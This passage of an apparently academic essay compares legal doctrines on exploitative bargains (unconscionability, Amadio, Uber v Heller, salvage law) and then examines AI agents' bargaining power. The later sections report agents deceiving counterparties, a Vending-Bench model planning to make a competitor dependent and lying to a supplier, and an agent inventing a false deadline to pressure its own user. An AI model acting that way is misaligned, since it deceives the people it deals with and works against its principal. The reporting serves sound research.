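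American courts usually look for both, though in California strong evidence of one can make up for weaker evidence of the other. One reason to consider them together, according to Wright, is that a one-sided bargain is itself evidence that the parties had unequal power. If someone promises their life savings for a short boat trip, we can guess that no other boat was available.

Wright left open whether Williams's contract was unconscionable and sent the case back, because the trial court had made no findings on the question. His opinion does not make clear whether the problem was the repossession clause or the sale of an expensive stereo to someone so poor. Judge Danaher, who dissented, thought Williams had understood her position exactly. He added that people on welfare may need credit, and that shops that give it to them may need to cover the risk.

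Congress had recently adopted section 2-302 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law for commercial transactions, for the District of Columbia. It came too late to govern Williams's contracts, but Wright treated it as persuasive. In the standard wording, which appears in the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2-302*, a judge who finds a contract or clause unconscionable may:

- refuse to enforce the contract,
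- enforce the rest of the contract without the unconscionable clause, or
- limit how the clause applies, to avoid an unconscionable result.

Under the second option, the store could still have repossessed the stereo, but Williams would have kept the goods that her earlier payments would otherwise have covered. The official comment, which the D.C. Council publishes with its code, illustrates the third option with a 1937 Utah case about a sale of ketchup. The contract limited the time the buyer had to complain, but the court held that this limit did not apply to defects that only a microscope could reveal.

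According to the comment, the aim is to prevent "oppression and unfair surprise", not to undo a division of risks merely because one party had superior bargaining power. This is hard to reconcile with Wright's view that gross inequality of power can remove meaningful choice. Under the comment's approach, the drowning swimmer would have to show oppression, because nothing about the boat owner's price is hidden or surprising. Section 2-302 covers sales of goods, but the Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes notes that courts have since made the rule part of the general law of contract, so it could also apply to a rescue.

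### What the stronger party must know

The store that sold to Williams knew how poor she was. Other legal systems differ on whether a court must find such knowledge before it can help the weaker party.

In *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio* (1983), an Italian-born couple in their seventies, with limited English, mortgaged a property to guarantee the debts of their son's company. Their son had told them the guarantee was limited to $50,000 and six months, but it had no limit on either the amount or the time. The bank manager who brought the papers to their kitchen corrected them about the time but not the amount. He also knew that the company could not pay its debts, because the bank had been paying some of its cheques and bouncing others to make it look prosperous. The company soon collapsed, and the bank demanded nearly $240,000 from the couple.

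The High Court of Australia set the guarantee aside. In the extracts of *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio* on Australian Contract Law, Justice Deane gives two conditions for relief. The weaker party must have a special disability that removes any reasonable degree of equality between the parties, and this must be evident enough to the stronger party that accepting the weaker party's agreement is unfair. If both conditions are met, the stronger party must show that the transaction was "fair, just and reasonable". Justice Mason explains that the disadvantage must seriously affect a person's ability to judge their own interests, so an ordinary difference in bargaining power is not enough. The stronger party must also know about the disadvantage, or know facts that would make a reasonable person suspect it.

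Mason's wording is hard to apply to people who are desperate but clear-headed, such as the swimmer, whose judgement may be good. But Mason also quoted an older formula from Justice Kitto, which asks whether illness, financial need or other circumstances affect a person's ability to "conserve" their own interests. A swimmer with only one possible rescuer can be unable to protect their interests even when they know what those interests are.

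The High Court of Australia took a narrow view of special disadvantage in a later case, *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v CG Berbatis Holdings Pty Ltd* (2003). The Robertses owned a fish and chip shop and had no right to renew their lease. A buyer would pay $65,500 for the business only if he could have a lease. The landlords agreed to a new one on condition that the couple drop their claims for overcharging. Mrs Roberts put the overpayments at about $50,000, though the claims turned out to be worth less than $3,000. Chief Justice Gleeson found no special disadvantage. The couple had legal advice and made a rational choice, but lacked, he wrote, the "ability to get their own way".

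Gleeson also relied on something close to the non-worseness claim. The landlords were entitled to refuse a new lease. He argued that if attaching a condition to one were unlawful, they would have been safest refusing any discussion, which would have left the tenants far worse off. But landlords who could not impose the condition might have granted the lease anyway to keep the shop occupied, just as Wertheimer's monopolist might still deal. The Robertses were also business owners who stood to lose only a sale, so we can infer little from the case about how the court would treat someone facing death or hunger.

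Australian courts have since required a more culpable state of mind in the stronger party. In 2013, when a gambler sued a casino that had accepted his bets, the High Court required proof of a "predatory state of mind". Bigwood, Ridge and Paterson object in *The Amadio Principle Four Decades On* that the bank in Amadio would have escaped liability under this test. Deane had expressly cleared its manager of dishonesty and found only that he had closed his eyes to the couple's weakness. They propose that courts should also give relief when a stronger party knows enough about the other's disadvantage but carelessly fails to take reasonable steps to avoid profiting from it.

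The Supreme Court of Canada went further in *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2020). David Heller delivered food in Toronto for about C$400 to C$600 a week. To use Uber's app, he had to click "I agree" to a contract of around 14 pages that required every dispute to go to mediation and then arbitration in the Netherlands. Starting this process would cost him US$14,500, most of what he earned in a year, and this cost wasn't listed in the contract. The majority held that the arbitration clause was unconscionable, so Heller could take his claim to an Ontario court.

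The Canadian test for unconscionability requires an inequality of bargaining power, meaning that one party cannot adequately protect their interests when making the contract, and an improvident bargain, meaning one that unduly benefits the stronger party or unduly harms the weaker one. Uber wanted the court to also require proof that the stronger party had knowingly taken advantage. The majority refused, because inadvertent exploitation leaves the weaker party just as badly off. The Supreme Court of Canada's plain-language summary, *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2020), states that courts can set aside an agreement that gives the stronger party too much "even if it doesn't mean to". Vrousalis makes a similar point about a poor man who sells his coat to a buyer who thinks the seller is rich.

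The majority also explained that a judge assessing a bargain with a desperate person should ask whether the stronger party gained too much. Looking only for a loss to the desperate person would not work, because almost any agreement will leave them better off than they were. A price far from the usual market price is one sign that the stronger party's gain is excessive. Legal advice may not protect the desperate person, since a lawyer can explain the terms but cannot provide an alternative to accepting them.

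Section 138(2) of the German Civil Code voids a transaction if someone exploits another person's "predicament, inexperience, lack of sound judgment or considerable weakness of will" (Federal Ministry of Justice translation) to obtain benefits clearly disproportionate to what they give in return. The swimmer is plainly in a predicament, so they would not have to show that panic affected their judgement. But German courts find exploitation only if the stronger party knew of both the weakness and the disproportion.

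Max-EuP 2012's *Laesio Enormis*, an encyclopedia entry on European private law, contrasts this rule with an older one under which a sale could be undone solely because its price was too far from the just price. German law still gives some weight to price alone. A claimant who cannot prove exploitation may rely on section 138(1), which voids transactions that offend common decency. Judges may infer a blameworthy attitude if one side's performance is worth about twice the other's.

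Comparing the two sides of a bargain requires a value for each, which can be hard to calculate. In a case that the University of Texas School of Law has translated, a woman sold land for 100,000 marks, a pension of 1,400 marks a month for life and the free use of one floor of the house. The claimant, one of her children, put the land's value at 860,000 marks or more. If the seller could expect to live another 20 years, the pension would come to 336,000 marks before any adjustment for inflation or interest. The buyers would then pay about half the alleged value, plus the housing. If she could expect only five years, they would pay less than a quarter of it in money.

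| Test | Weakness required | Terms required | Must the stronger party know of the weakness? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and section 2-302 | No meaningful choice, in Wright's words | Unreasonably favourable to the other party | Not expressly | Court refuses the contract, or removes or limits a clause |
| Amadio | Special disadvantage | Stronger party must show that they were fair | Yes, or have reason to suspect it | Court sets the transaction aside, wholly or on conditions |
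| Uber v. Heller | Inability to protect one's interests | Improvident | No | Court refuses to enforce the contract or clause |
| German Civil Code, section 138(2) | Predicament, inexperience, poor judgement or weak will | Clearly disproportionate | Yes | Transaction is void |

### Salvage

The Canadian majority's classic example of necessity is a rescue at sea. In *The Medina* (1876), about 550 pilgrims were stuck on a rock in the Red Sea, and the captain of a passing ship demanded £4,000 to take them to Jeddah. An English court set the agreement aside and allowed the captain £1,800.

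*The Port Caledonia and The Anna* (1903) concerned two ships that were sheltering from bad weather when one dragged its anchors and drifted dangerously close to the other. A tug arrived, and its master demanded "£1,000 or no rope". The ship's master agreed, but Justice Bucknill later refused to enforce the promise and awarded the tug £200. The tug's master had not caused the danger or deceived anyone, and the ship's master had understood the price.

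In *Post v. Jones* (1857), the US Supreme Court refused to treat the auction of a stranded ship's cargo as a real sale. The American whaling ship *Richmond* had run aground on a barren coast near the Bering Strait with a large cargo of whale oil. The only possible buyers were the captains of other whaling ships nearby, who bought the oil at auction for a dollar a barrel or less. The *Richmond*'s owners sued, and Justice Grier wrote that there had been "no market, no money, no competition". The Court allowed the owners to recover the value of the oil, but gave the buyers a salvage reward because they had saved it from almost certain loss.

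The auction is a warning against equating a fair price with a market price. The highest bidder won, but the bidders had little reason to compete, and the seller could not wait for others to arrive.

The 1989 International Convention on Salvage, which many maritime countries have joined, turns these decisions into a general rule. Under Article 7, a court may annul or change a salvage contract in either of two situations:

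- a party agreed under undue influence or the influence of danger, and the terms are inequitable, or
- the payment is far too large or far too small for the services the rescuer actually provided.

Neither situation requires a threat or proof that the rescuer meant to take advantage. The second does not require a court to find that either party was weak, and it also protects rescuers, who may agree to a small fee before discovering how difficult the work will be.

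Cutting excessive prices would not help ships for long if it made tugs stop attempting rescues. Salvage law therefore gives rescuers a right to payment even when nobody has promised them anything. They normally earn a reward only if they save some property, a principle known as "no cure, no pay". Under Article 13 of the Convention, courts set the reward to encourage salvage, considering, among other things, the danger, the rescuer's skill, time, expenses and risks, the value of the property saved, and how well equipped and ready the rescuer was. The reward cannot exceed the value of the property saved.

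Suppose, with invented costs, that each attempt costs a tug £120, including a share of the cost of waiting for emergencies, and that three attempts in four succeed. The tug must then earn an average of £160 per success to break even. A reward of £200, as in *The Port Caledonia*, would give it an average profit of £30 per attempt, while a reward of £1,000 would give it £630. The lower reward would still keep the tug in business and would save the ship's owner £800.

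Courts consider a rescuer's readiness, so they can award a professional crew more than someone who was already out fishing. This means they don't have to choose a single competitive market for comparison, whereas Wertheimer's method requires one. Rewards also give the rescuer some share of what the owner gains, so the owner of a valuable ship may pay more than the owner of an old one for the same tow. The extra money helps pay for failed attempts and for rescuing ships worth very little.

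Setting the reward afterwards also avoids having to guess where to cap the price of generators. If a court instead awarded each trader their costs plus $400, the trader with costs of $800 would receive $1,200 and the one with costs of $1,500 would receive $1,900. Both would come, and a resident who values a generator at $3,000 would gain $1,800 or $1,100, more than the $1,000 they gained at the original price. The court would need reliable evidence of costs, though, and traders would have to trust it to be generous. Traders who expected to recover every cost would also have little reason to keep costs low.

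Salvage works partly because both sides can rely on established institutions. Lloyd's Open Form, a standard contract in use since the early twentieth century, lets a rescuer start work before the parties agree on a price, and an arbitrator in London decides the reward later. The captain of a sinking ship therefore does not have to bargain during the emergency, and the rescuer can help first without losing the chance to be paid.

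The Convention treats people differently from property. Article 10 requires a ship's master to help anyone in danger of being lost at sea, unless doing so would seriously endanger the ship or those on board. Under Article 16, people whose lives are saved owe the rescuer nothing, though national law may provide otherwise, and a rescuer who saves lives while others save the ship can claim a share of their reward. Where these rules apply, a boat owner who demands a swimmer's life savings for rescue is threatening to neglect a legal duty, which would be coercion on Wertheimer's account. A drawback is that the law relies on duty in the cases where help matters most, since someone who saves only a swimmer earns nothing, while someone who saves only an empty ship may earn a great deal.

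The Convention contains no similar duty to save a ship or its cargo. The tug's master in *The Port Caledonia* could have refused to save the ship, yet the court still cut his price. Salvage law therefore limits what rescuers may charge even when they are free to refuse to help.

### Vagueness and paternalism

Arthur Leff, who introduced the terms procedural and substantive unconscionability in *Unconscionability and the Code* (1967), severely criticized section 2-302. He thought its drafters had replaced a real standard with a word that expressed disapproval. The official comment supports his view, since its basic test, whether clauses are so one-sided "as to be unconscionable", is circular. Swanson (2001), in *Unconscionable Quandary*, likewise calls the undefined concept a "wild card" in contract law.

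Leff also distrusted the older cases the doctrine came from, in which judges had often protected sailors, young heirs and other people they presumed to be foolish. A court that treats poor customers the same way may help one of them while implying that they all need someone else to manage their affairs.

Justice Brown raised the problem of vagueness again in *Uber*. He agreed that the arbitration clause was invalid, but only because it violated public policy by keeping any independent body from deciding Heller's claim. He thought the majority had greatly expanded unconscionability without explaining how judges should apply it. The majority answered that fairness depends on context and cannot be an exact science. This is true, but it doesn't help a business know in advance what it may charge. Salvage shows that courts can be flexible and still give more guidance, since Article 13 lists what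 counts towards the reward and past awards provide examples.

Richard Epstein objected in *Unconscionability: A Critical Reappraisal* (1975) that the doctrine can hurt other customers. He accepted that it could help courts catch fraud, duress and incompetence that are hard to prove, but opposed using it to reject terms merely because they look harsh. His best example is the repossession clause in *Williams*. Used furniture loses value quickly. If a customer stops paying for a $500 stereo while still owing $480, and the store can resell it for only $200, the store loses $280. A claim on the customer's other goods reduces this loss. Without that claim, the store may ask for a larger deposit, raise its prices or refuse to sell to poor people on credit.

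This argument is good for shops that compete for customers, because their terms may reflect real costs, but it is much weaker for a sole rescuer. A tug owner who can make a profit at £200 does not need £1,000 to cover the risk of helping.

*Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (Shiffrin, 2000) argues that a court isn't necessarily being paternalistic when it refuses to enforce a deal that a competent adult chose to make. Shiffrin defines paternalism, roughly, as taking over a decision that belongs to someone else because you think your own judgement or agency is better than theirs. A court can instead refuse because it doesn't want to help one person exploit another. It can believe that a drowning swimmer made an excellent decision in promising their savings to a rescuer and still decline to enforce the promise.

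Courts have sometimes described what they do in this way. The Harvard Law Review's comment on the Canadian decision *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2021) opens with the question of when an agreement "drive[s] too hard a bargain for a court of conscience to assist". The phrase comes from *Campbell Soup Co. v. Wentz* (1948), which the official comment on section 2-302 also cites. Campbell had agreed to buy farmers' carrots for at most $30 a ton, and wanted a court to make the farmers deliver after the market price reached $90. The judges refused because the company's printed contract was too one-sided, though they did not object to the price. For instance, the contract let Campbell reject carrots that the farmers then could not sell elsewhere without its permission.

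Shiffrin's argument explains a refusal like this better than some other remedies. If the swimmer has already paid, a court can help only by ordering the boat owner to return the money, which goes beyond declining to assist. In salvage, a court replaces the agreed price with one of its own. Shiffrin could reply that the law also assists exploiters when it protects their right to keep the money, much as Anderson says the state supports employers' power by protecting their property. But by that reasoning the state assists in every transaction it leaves alone, and courts would need another way to decide when to step in.

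Shiffrin shows that courts can help people without insulting them, but Epstein's worry remains that shops will stop selling to poor people on credit, even if the courts' motive is respectful.

### Whether the law looks for coercion or exploitation

The German Civil Code deals with threats and exploitation separately. In the University of Texas School of Law's partial translation, *Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*, section 123 lets someone cancel an agreement that another person obtained by an unlawful threat, up to a year after the pressure ends. Under section 138(2), an exploitative bargain is void from the start, so nobody has to cancel it. German law therefore doesn't need to stretch the idea of a threat to cover desperate people, and it doesn't treat exploitation as a lesser form of coercion.

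The Australian judges drew a similar distinction. Deane said that duress and undue influence concern the quality of the weaker party's consent, while unconscionable dealing concerns the stronger party's conduct. Mason added that a victim of unconscionable conduct may have acted independently and voluntarily. This is close to Wertheimer's view that a person can validly consent to a bargain and still be exploited by it.

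American and Canadian judges use the language of coercion more. Wright wrote of a lack of meaningful choice and doubted that someone in Williams's position had really consented to all the terms. The Canadian majority thought dire need could impair a person's ability to contract freely. But a swimmer who agreed to pay $50 for fuel had no more choice than one who promised $200,000, and a court applying these tests would probably not object to the $50. Judges examine the terms because one party lacked choice, but they decide the case on the terms themselves.

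On the whole, the law of unconscionability and salvage follows the exploitation account and leaves threats to the separate doctrine of duress. It also gives some weight to Zimmerman's concern with who put the weaker party in danger. Under Article 18 of the Salvage Convention, rescuers can lose some or all of their reward if their own fault made the rescue necessary or more difficult. A tug that carelessly rams a ship and then rescues it may therefore get nothing, whereas a tug that finds a ship already in trouble and demands too much still receives a fair reward.

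## Bargaining power of AI agents over people and weaker agents

The tug's master in *The Port Caledonia* could ask for £1,000 because he had the only rope. He did not need to bargain well or know what the ship's owner could afford. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that acts and bargains on its own within a task set by someone else, could also be the only source of help, but it might have other advantages, such as bargaining skill or knowledge of what the other side can afford.

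An AI agent might bargain more skilfully than the other side, for example by opening with a more favourable price or conceding more slowly. It might also know the other side's reservation price, or negotiate at a scale that no human could. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that Walmart has used AI agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, which would be too expensive with human staff. A company with ten thousand negotiations under way also loses little if one fails, while the person on the other side may have only that one.

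Skill, knowledge, scale and control of what the other side needs don't always go together. This matters for the proposal, made by several writers, to give everyone an AI agent to bargain for them. Such an agent would help much more against a brilliant negotiator selling bread on a street full of bakeries than against a poor negotiator who owns the only well.

### What a skilled representative can change

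We can write the price in any bargain as

p = s + k(b − s)

where s and b are the seller's and buyer's reservation prices, and k is the share of the surplus that goes to the seller. Bargaining skill affects k. The buyer's alternatives affect b, because nobody knowingly pays more than they would have to pay elsewhere.

Take the swimmer again, with $200,000 in savings and a rescue that costs $50.

| Boat owner's share of the surplus | Price with no other boat | Price if another boat would charge $60 |
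|---|---|---|
| All of it | $200,000 | $60 |
| Half | $100,025 | $55 |
| One tenth | $20,045 | $51 |

An AI agent that bargained as well as the boat owner might save the swimmer about $100,000. An exceptionally skilled agent might save $180,000, but the swimmer would still pay about 400 times what the rescue cost. If a second boat were nearby, the swimmer would pay $60 even with the worst negotiator.

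Even an extraordinarily capable agent in the swimmer's position would struggle to get a good share, because it would have little to threaten the boat owner with. If talks fail, the boat owner loses some profit, while the swimmer dies. The price under the Nash bargaining solution reflects this difference.

A representative can sometimes improve a person's alternative to accepting an offer. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on markets with AI agents, considers agents that search for people as well as negotiate for them. In a rescue at sea, if a second boat is within radio range, an agent that calls it does far more good than one that argues with the first, but searching cannot help if there is only one boat.

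### A seller who knows what each buyer would pay

Suppose five buyers value a good at $11, $12, $14, $16 and $40, and each unit costs the seller $2. No one else sells it, and the buyers can't resell it to each other.

| Price | Units sold | Seller's profit | Buyers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11 for everyone | 5 | $45 | $38 |
| $12 for everyone | 4 | $40 | $34 |
| $14 for everyone | 3 | $36 | $28 |
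| $16 for everyone | 2 | $28 | $24 |
| $40 for everyone | 1 | $38 | $0 |
| Each buyer's own value | 5 | $83 | $0 |

A seller who must charge everyone the same does best at $11. One who knows each buyer's value can charge exactly that, and takes the whole surplus of $83. (In practice the seller might stop a few cents short, to give each buyer a reason to accept.)

Most of the extra profit comes from one person. If the seller could recognise only the $40 buyer, and charged the others $11, profit would already be $74. That buyer may be rich or may need the good far more urgently than the others, and the seller doesn't have to know which.

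Personal prices can also help people. A sixth buyer who could pay only $5 gets nothing when everyone pays $11, and the seller would not lower the price to $5 for all six, because profit would fall to $18. A seller who can charge this buyer $4 makes another $2, and the buyer gains $1. This is a good reason to give discounts to people who can't pay the usual price, but it does not justify charging the $40 buyer more.

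Here a personal agent can help a buyer by not revealing how much the buyer would pay. If the seller can't find out who values the good at $40, the best price is $11 again, and that buyer keeps a gain of $29. This works only because the other four buyers aren't desperate and would refuse to pay $40. If all five valued the good at $40, the seller would charge that much without knowing anything about them individually. Locke's starving town of Dunkirk was in this position.

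Knowing the most that each buyer would pay also helps a seller little when it has rivals, because competition would push the price close to $2 even if every seller knew this.

### How much skill is worth

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured the value of a better agent in a market for real goods. In December 2025 the AI company recruited 69 of its employees, gave each $100 to spend, and had its model Claude interview them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone.

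Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then its frontier model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, as their agent instead. Afterward, people exchanged their belongings as agreed in one of the all-Opus runs, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

People whose agent was Opus completed about two more deals each than people whose agent was Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Each difference is roughly a fifth of the median price, which was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic cautions that the agents chose their own deals, so part of Opus's advantage may have come from finding better opportunities rather than from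 haggling.

The participants hardly noticed the difference between the models, rating the fairness of deals by Opus at 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku at 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. By then, Anthropic had shown them the results of all four runs, but not which models had produced them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively did not significantly change its prices.

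Nobody in Project Deal was desperate. The participants were volunteers trading things they could spare, and anyone who made no deal kept their belongings and the $100. So the experiment shows how much negotiating skill matters between people who can walk away, and it suggests that they may not complain when they get a worse deal. Someone who has to sell a bike to pay the rent might look at the price more carefully, but would be less able to refuse a low offer.

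How much a better model improves the price can depend on which side it bargains for. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine older models, including o3, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-3.5, bargain over cars, electronics and houses. The stronger models generally did better, but the seller's model mattered much more than the buyer's. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, the best and worst buyers' discounts differed by only 2.6 percentage points, while with GPT-3.5 as the buyer, changing the seller's model changed the discount by up to 14.9 points. If this is still true of newer models, shops will gain more from upgrading their agents than customers will from upgrading theirs.

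Liang and Xu's July 2026 study covers nine models from three companies, including GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max. Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one took the larger share. GPT-5-mini got 35% of the surplus when it bought from GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.2 got 52% when it bought from GPT-5-mini. But Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's strongest model in the study, kept only 27% when selling to the other companies' best models. Liang and Xu conclude that the company behind a model is a better predictor of who gets the surplus than the model's general ability. Anthropic compared only its own models, so its result doesn't conflict with this one.

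### Agents that know the other side's limit

The seller in the pricing example uses knowledge to set a profitable price. AI agents that have to haggle have been surprisingly bad at profiting from what they know.

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B each bargain with a copy of itself over cheap goods such as rice and soap. In some trials both sides were told each other's reservation price, and in others only one was. Economic theory predicts that an agent with this extra information will take most of the surplus, but with all five models it took less than half. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the buyer got 70% of the surplus when only the seller was told the other side's reservation price, and the seller got 68% when only the buyer was told.

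The researchers think the informed agent conceded too much in response to the other side's opening price. It wasn't holding back out of honesty. Another AI model, acting as judge, found that informed agents regularly misled the other side about their own limits, though they rarely lied outright.

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, studied a more complicated bargain, a car sale with ten terms to settle, including price, delivery date and warranty. They used Qwen3-235B and repeated the work with DeepSeek-R1. Some agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. Their written reasoning shows that they understood these priorities early on, but they tended to give the other side what it wanted without getting enough in return. When only the seller had the list, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither had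 it. The researchers then had the agents write down what they would give and ask for before each offer, but this didn't make the final agreements more efficient.

This is little reassurance, because companies that sell through AI agents have an obvious reason to train them for profit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for its share of the surplus. When they trained it as a seller that knew the buyer's limit, its prices rose by 35% or 47% of the surplus, depending on the training method. The method that raised prices more pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so an ordinary buyer agent was accepting deals that lost money. The trained seller also became less honest. A company with no competitors could announce a price instead of negotiating.

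The same researchers trained a single model to play both buyer and seller against itself. The results mostly favoured the seller, even though both sides had the same training. The agents also closed fewer deals, so in some conditions the two sides together gained less than they had before training. Giving both sides equally strong agents therefore doesn't guarantee an equal split of the surplus or a larger total.

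### When one side cannot wait

Few experiments have put one side under pressure. Liang and Xu did so by having agents negotiate a supply contract in which each further round of offers reduced the value of a deal, sometimes by much more for one side. A patient party kept 90% of the value after each round, while the most impatient kept only 40%. Buyers got about 40% of the surplus on average when they were the impatient side, and about 71% when the seller was.

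The study's four factors together explained only about 15% of the variation in the buyer's share. Patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation, and the capability of the model for 8%. Being in a hurry therefore reduced an agent's share far more than running on a weaker model did. The agents also took less advantage of the impatient side than theory predicts. An impatient buyer got 40%, whereas ideal bargainers would have left it with about 13%.

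Of these experiments, this one is closest to the position of someone who needs money by Friday, but it leaves out the part of desperation that comes from having a worse alternative than the other side. Both sides got nothing if talks failed.

In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini negotiate over the price of a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. In some versions, one side had little time and a weak alternative to a deal. The models mostly did not adjust to this. When given full details of the house, GPT-4.1-nano settled at a median price of $235,000 whether the seller's position was strong or weak, and GPT-4o-mini settled at a median of $225,000 in both cases.

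These were small models, but that can't be the whole explanation, since Liang and Xu also used GPT-4o-mini. Another possible reason is that Liang and Xu told both agents exactly how much each side would lose by waiting. If so, agents may press a desperate person harder when they know exactly how much that person would lose.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, gives them more freedom to find ways of applying such pressure themselves. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the company's simulation, in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, choosing prices, ordering stock and negotiating with suppliers. In June 2026, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 had planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. The model wrote of "locking him into a dependent relationship where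 I control the supply chain". It also falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price.

The plan would have left the competitor with nowhere else to buy, and Fable 5 lied about having an alternative of its own. Both tactics seem to reflect an understanding on Fable 5's part that a bargain depends on what each side can do without a deal. The plan is also closer to Zimmerman's coercive monopolist, who buys up the penicillin before offering to sell it, than to a boat owner who happens to pass by.

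A month earlier, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* had described better behaviour from another Claude model, Opus 4.8, which turned down a chance to fix prices because it was "risky and probably against the rules". The post concludes that the model was avoiding bad consequences rather than acting on ethical grounds, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had talked about ethics and integrity. That motive is worrying when the other party is desperate, because people with no alternatives are usually the least able to punish mistreatment.

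The models' job in these simulations was to make money, and they may have suspected that no real people were involved. A competitor in a vending business is also far less desperate than a drowning swimmer. The simulations show that a model can think of making someone dependent on it, but they don't show what it would charge a person who already depended on it.

### A personal agent for everyone

Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were easy and inexpensive, a polluter and a neighbour could reach a private deal without regulation. Usually it isn't, because people have to find each other, negotiate and enforce what they agree. Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, wrote *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* in a personal capacity. The essay proposes that AI could remove most of these obstacles by giving everyone an advocate that knows their preferences and bargains for them all day.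 A family whose child has asthma could charge diesel trucks a fee to use their street, and the trucks' agents would decide whether to pay or take another route. Obadia (2026), writing for the British research agency ARIA, similarly imagines AI agents as people's "faithful representatives".

To address differences in skill, Krier proposes that governments or charities pay for basic agents for people who can't afford them, much as they provide public defenders. Krier expects the cost to keep falling, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's.

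A basic agent would still have to negotiate well enough, though. In Liang and Xu's study, one side accepted a loss-making contract in 36% of the negotiations between copies of GPT-4o-mini, but in none of those between copies of the strongest models. A free agent running on an outdated model could leave a poor person worse off than an ordinary price list would.

An agent bargaining for a desperate person would also have to be loyal to that person. Zhu and colleagues found that buyer agents with large budgets gave in sooner and got smaller discounts, even though they were instructed to pay as little as possible. An agent told that its principal would pay anything may give in early too. The principal could give it a lower limit, but then the agent might reject a deal that the principal desperately needs.

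Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested whether principals benefit from staying involved. They ran 11,200 negotiations with eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and had another AI model play the user. The side with a user present earned 13.7% more on average. About half of this gain came from a conversation before the negotiation, and a user who only sent messages like "I'll leave it to you" gained nothing.

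However, agents with a user present misled the other side about twice as often, and in 14.3% of games they behaved badly towards their own user. One told its user that it would finalise a deal unless they objected within two minutes, though there was no time limit. Someone already frightened of losing the deal would find such a deadline hard to resist.

Personal agents could also reduce a seller's knowledge advantage. Krier suggests privacy technology that would let agents communicate preferences without exposing the underlying data, which would help the $40 buyer stay hidden among the others. Krier also describes agents forming coalitions to match the other side's scale. For example, the agents of 10,000 residents could instantly agree on a joint price for accepting a factory's pollution.

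Coalitions are the most promising part of the proposal for people with little power, because they leave the stronger side with less if talks fail. Suppose the five buyers in the pricing example bargain through one agent and refuse to buy separately. The seller then earns nothing without a deal. If the two sides split the $83 surplus equally, the buyers gain $41.50 in total, a little more than at a single price of $11 and much more than if the seller charged each buyer their full value.

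Suppose the seller has only five units and could make a $70 profit by selling them to other people. A deal with the coalition then adds only $13, and an equal split gives the buyers $6.50 in total. The $40 buyer also has the most to lose if the talks fail, and so has the strongest reason to leave the coalition.

A coalition of residents is in a better bargaining position if the law lets them refuse a factory's pollution, because the factory then needs their permission. Ten thousand hungry people facing one food supplier can only refuse to buy, and they can't do that for long. Krier accepts that somebody has to decide who starts with which rights, and calls this "a constitutional choice, not a technicality".

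Krier also concedes that a poor farmer might sell pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because the farmer needs cash immediately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the farmer would normally want at least $5,000 for the rights and the factory would pay up to $6,000. Two equally skilled agents might split the difference and settle on $5,500. But a farmer who will lose the farm tomorrow without $500, and can't get it anywhere else, would accept as little as $500. If the same two agents split the difference again, they would settle on $3,250.

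The farmer's agent bargained as well as before, but the farmer lost $2,250. A $500 loan would have prevented the loss. If a lender exists, a personal agent might find one in seconds, which could help the farmer more than any amount of haggling. If nobody will lend, getting the $500 some other way would help the farmer more than a better negotiator would.

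## Which account should govern AI agents with far greater resources

A farmer who needs $500 by tomorrow and has only one buyer gains little from a better negotiator, so the price depends mostly on what the buyer's agent will ask for. The agent's developer and its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, can both restrict that. Zimmerman, Feinberg and Wertheimer would suggest different restrictions. None of them wrote about AI agents, so the cases and verdicts below extend their accounts.

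### Five cases

Suppose an AI agent buys and sells on behalf of a company worth $10 billion.

- The agent buys every dose of a medicine in a region. It then offers a dose, which usually costs $100, to a dying patient for $50,000.
- A fire destroys everyone else's stock of the medicine, and the agent asks a dying patient for $50,000 for one of its own doses.
- One of the agent's delivery drones passes a hiker who is dying of thirst. Dropping a bottle of water would cost $2, and the agent asks for $50,000.
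- The agent offers a destitute person $1 million to live on a dull but safe test diet for a year.
- A village of 200 people buys clean water from the agent every day. The agent sells other customers a $5,000 filter for cleaning their own water, but won't sell one to the village, because the village would then stop buying water.

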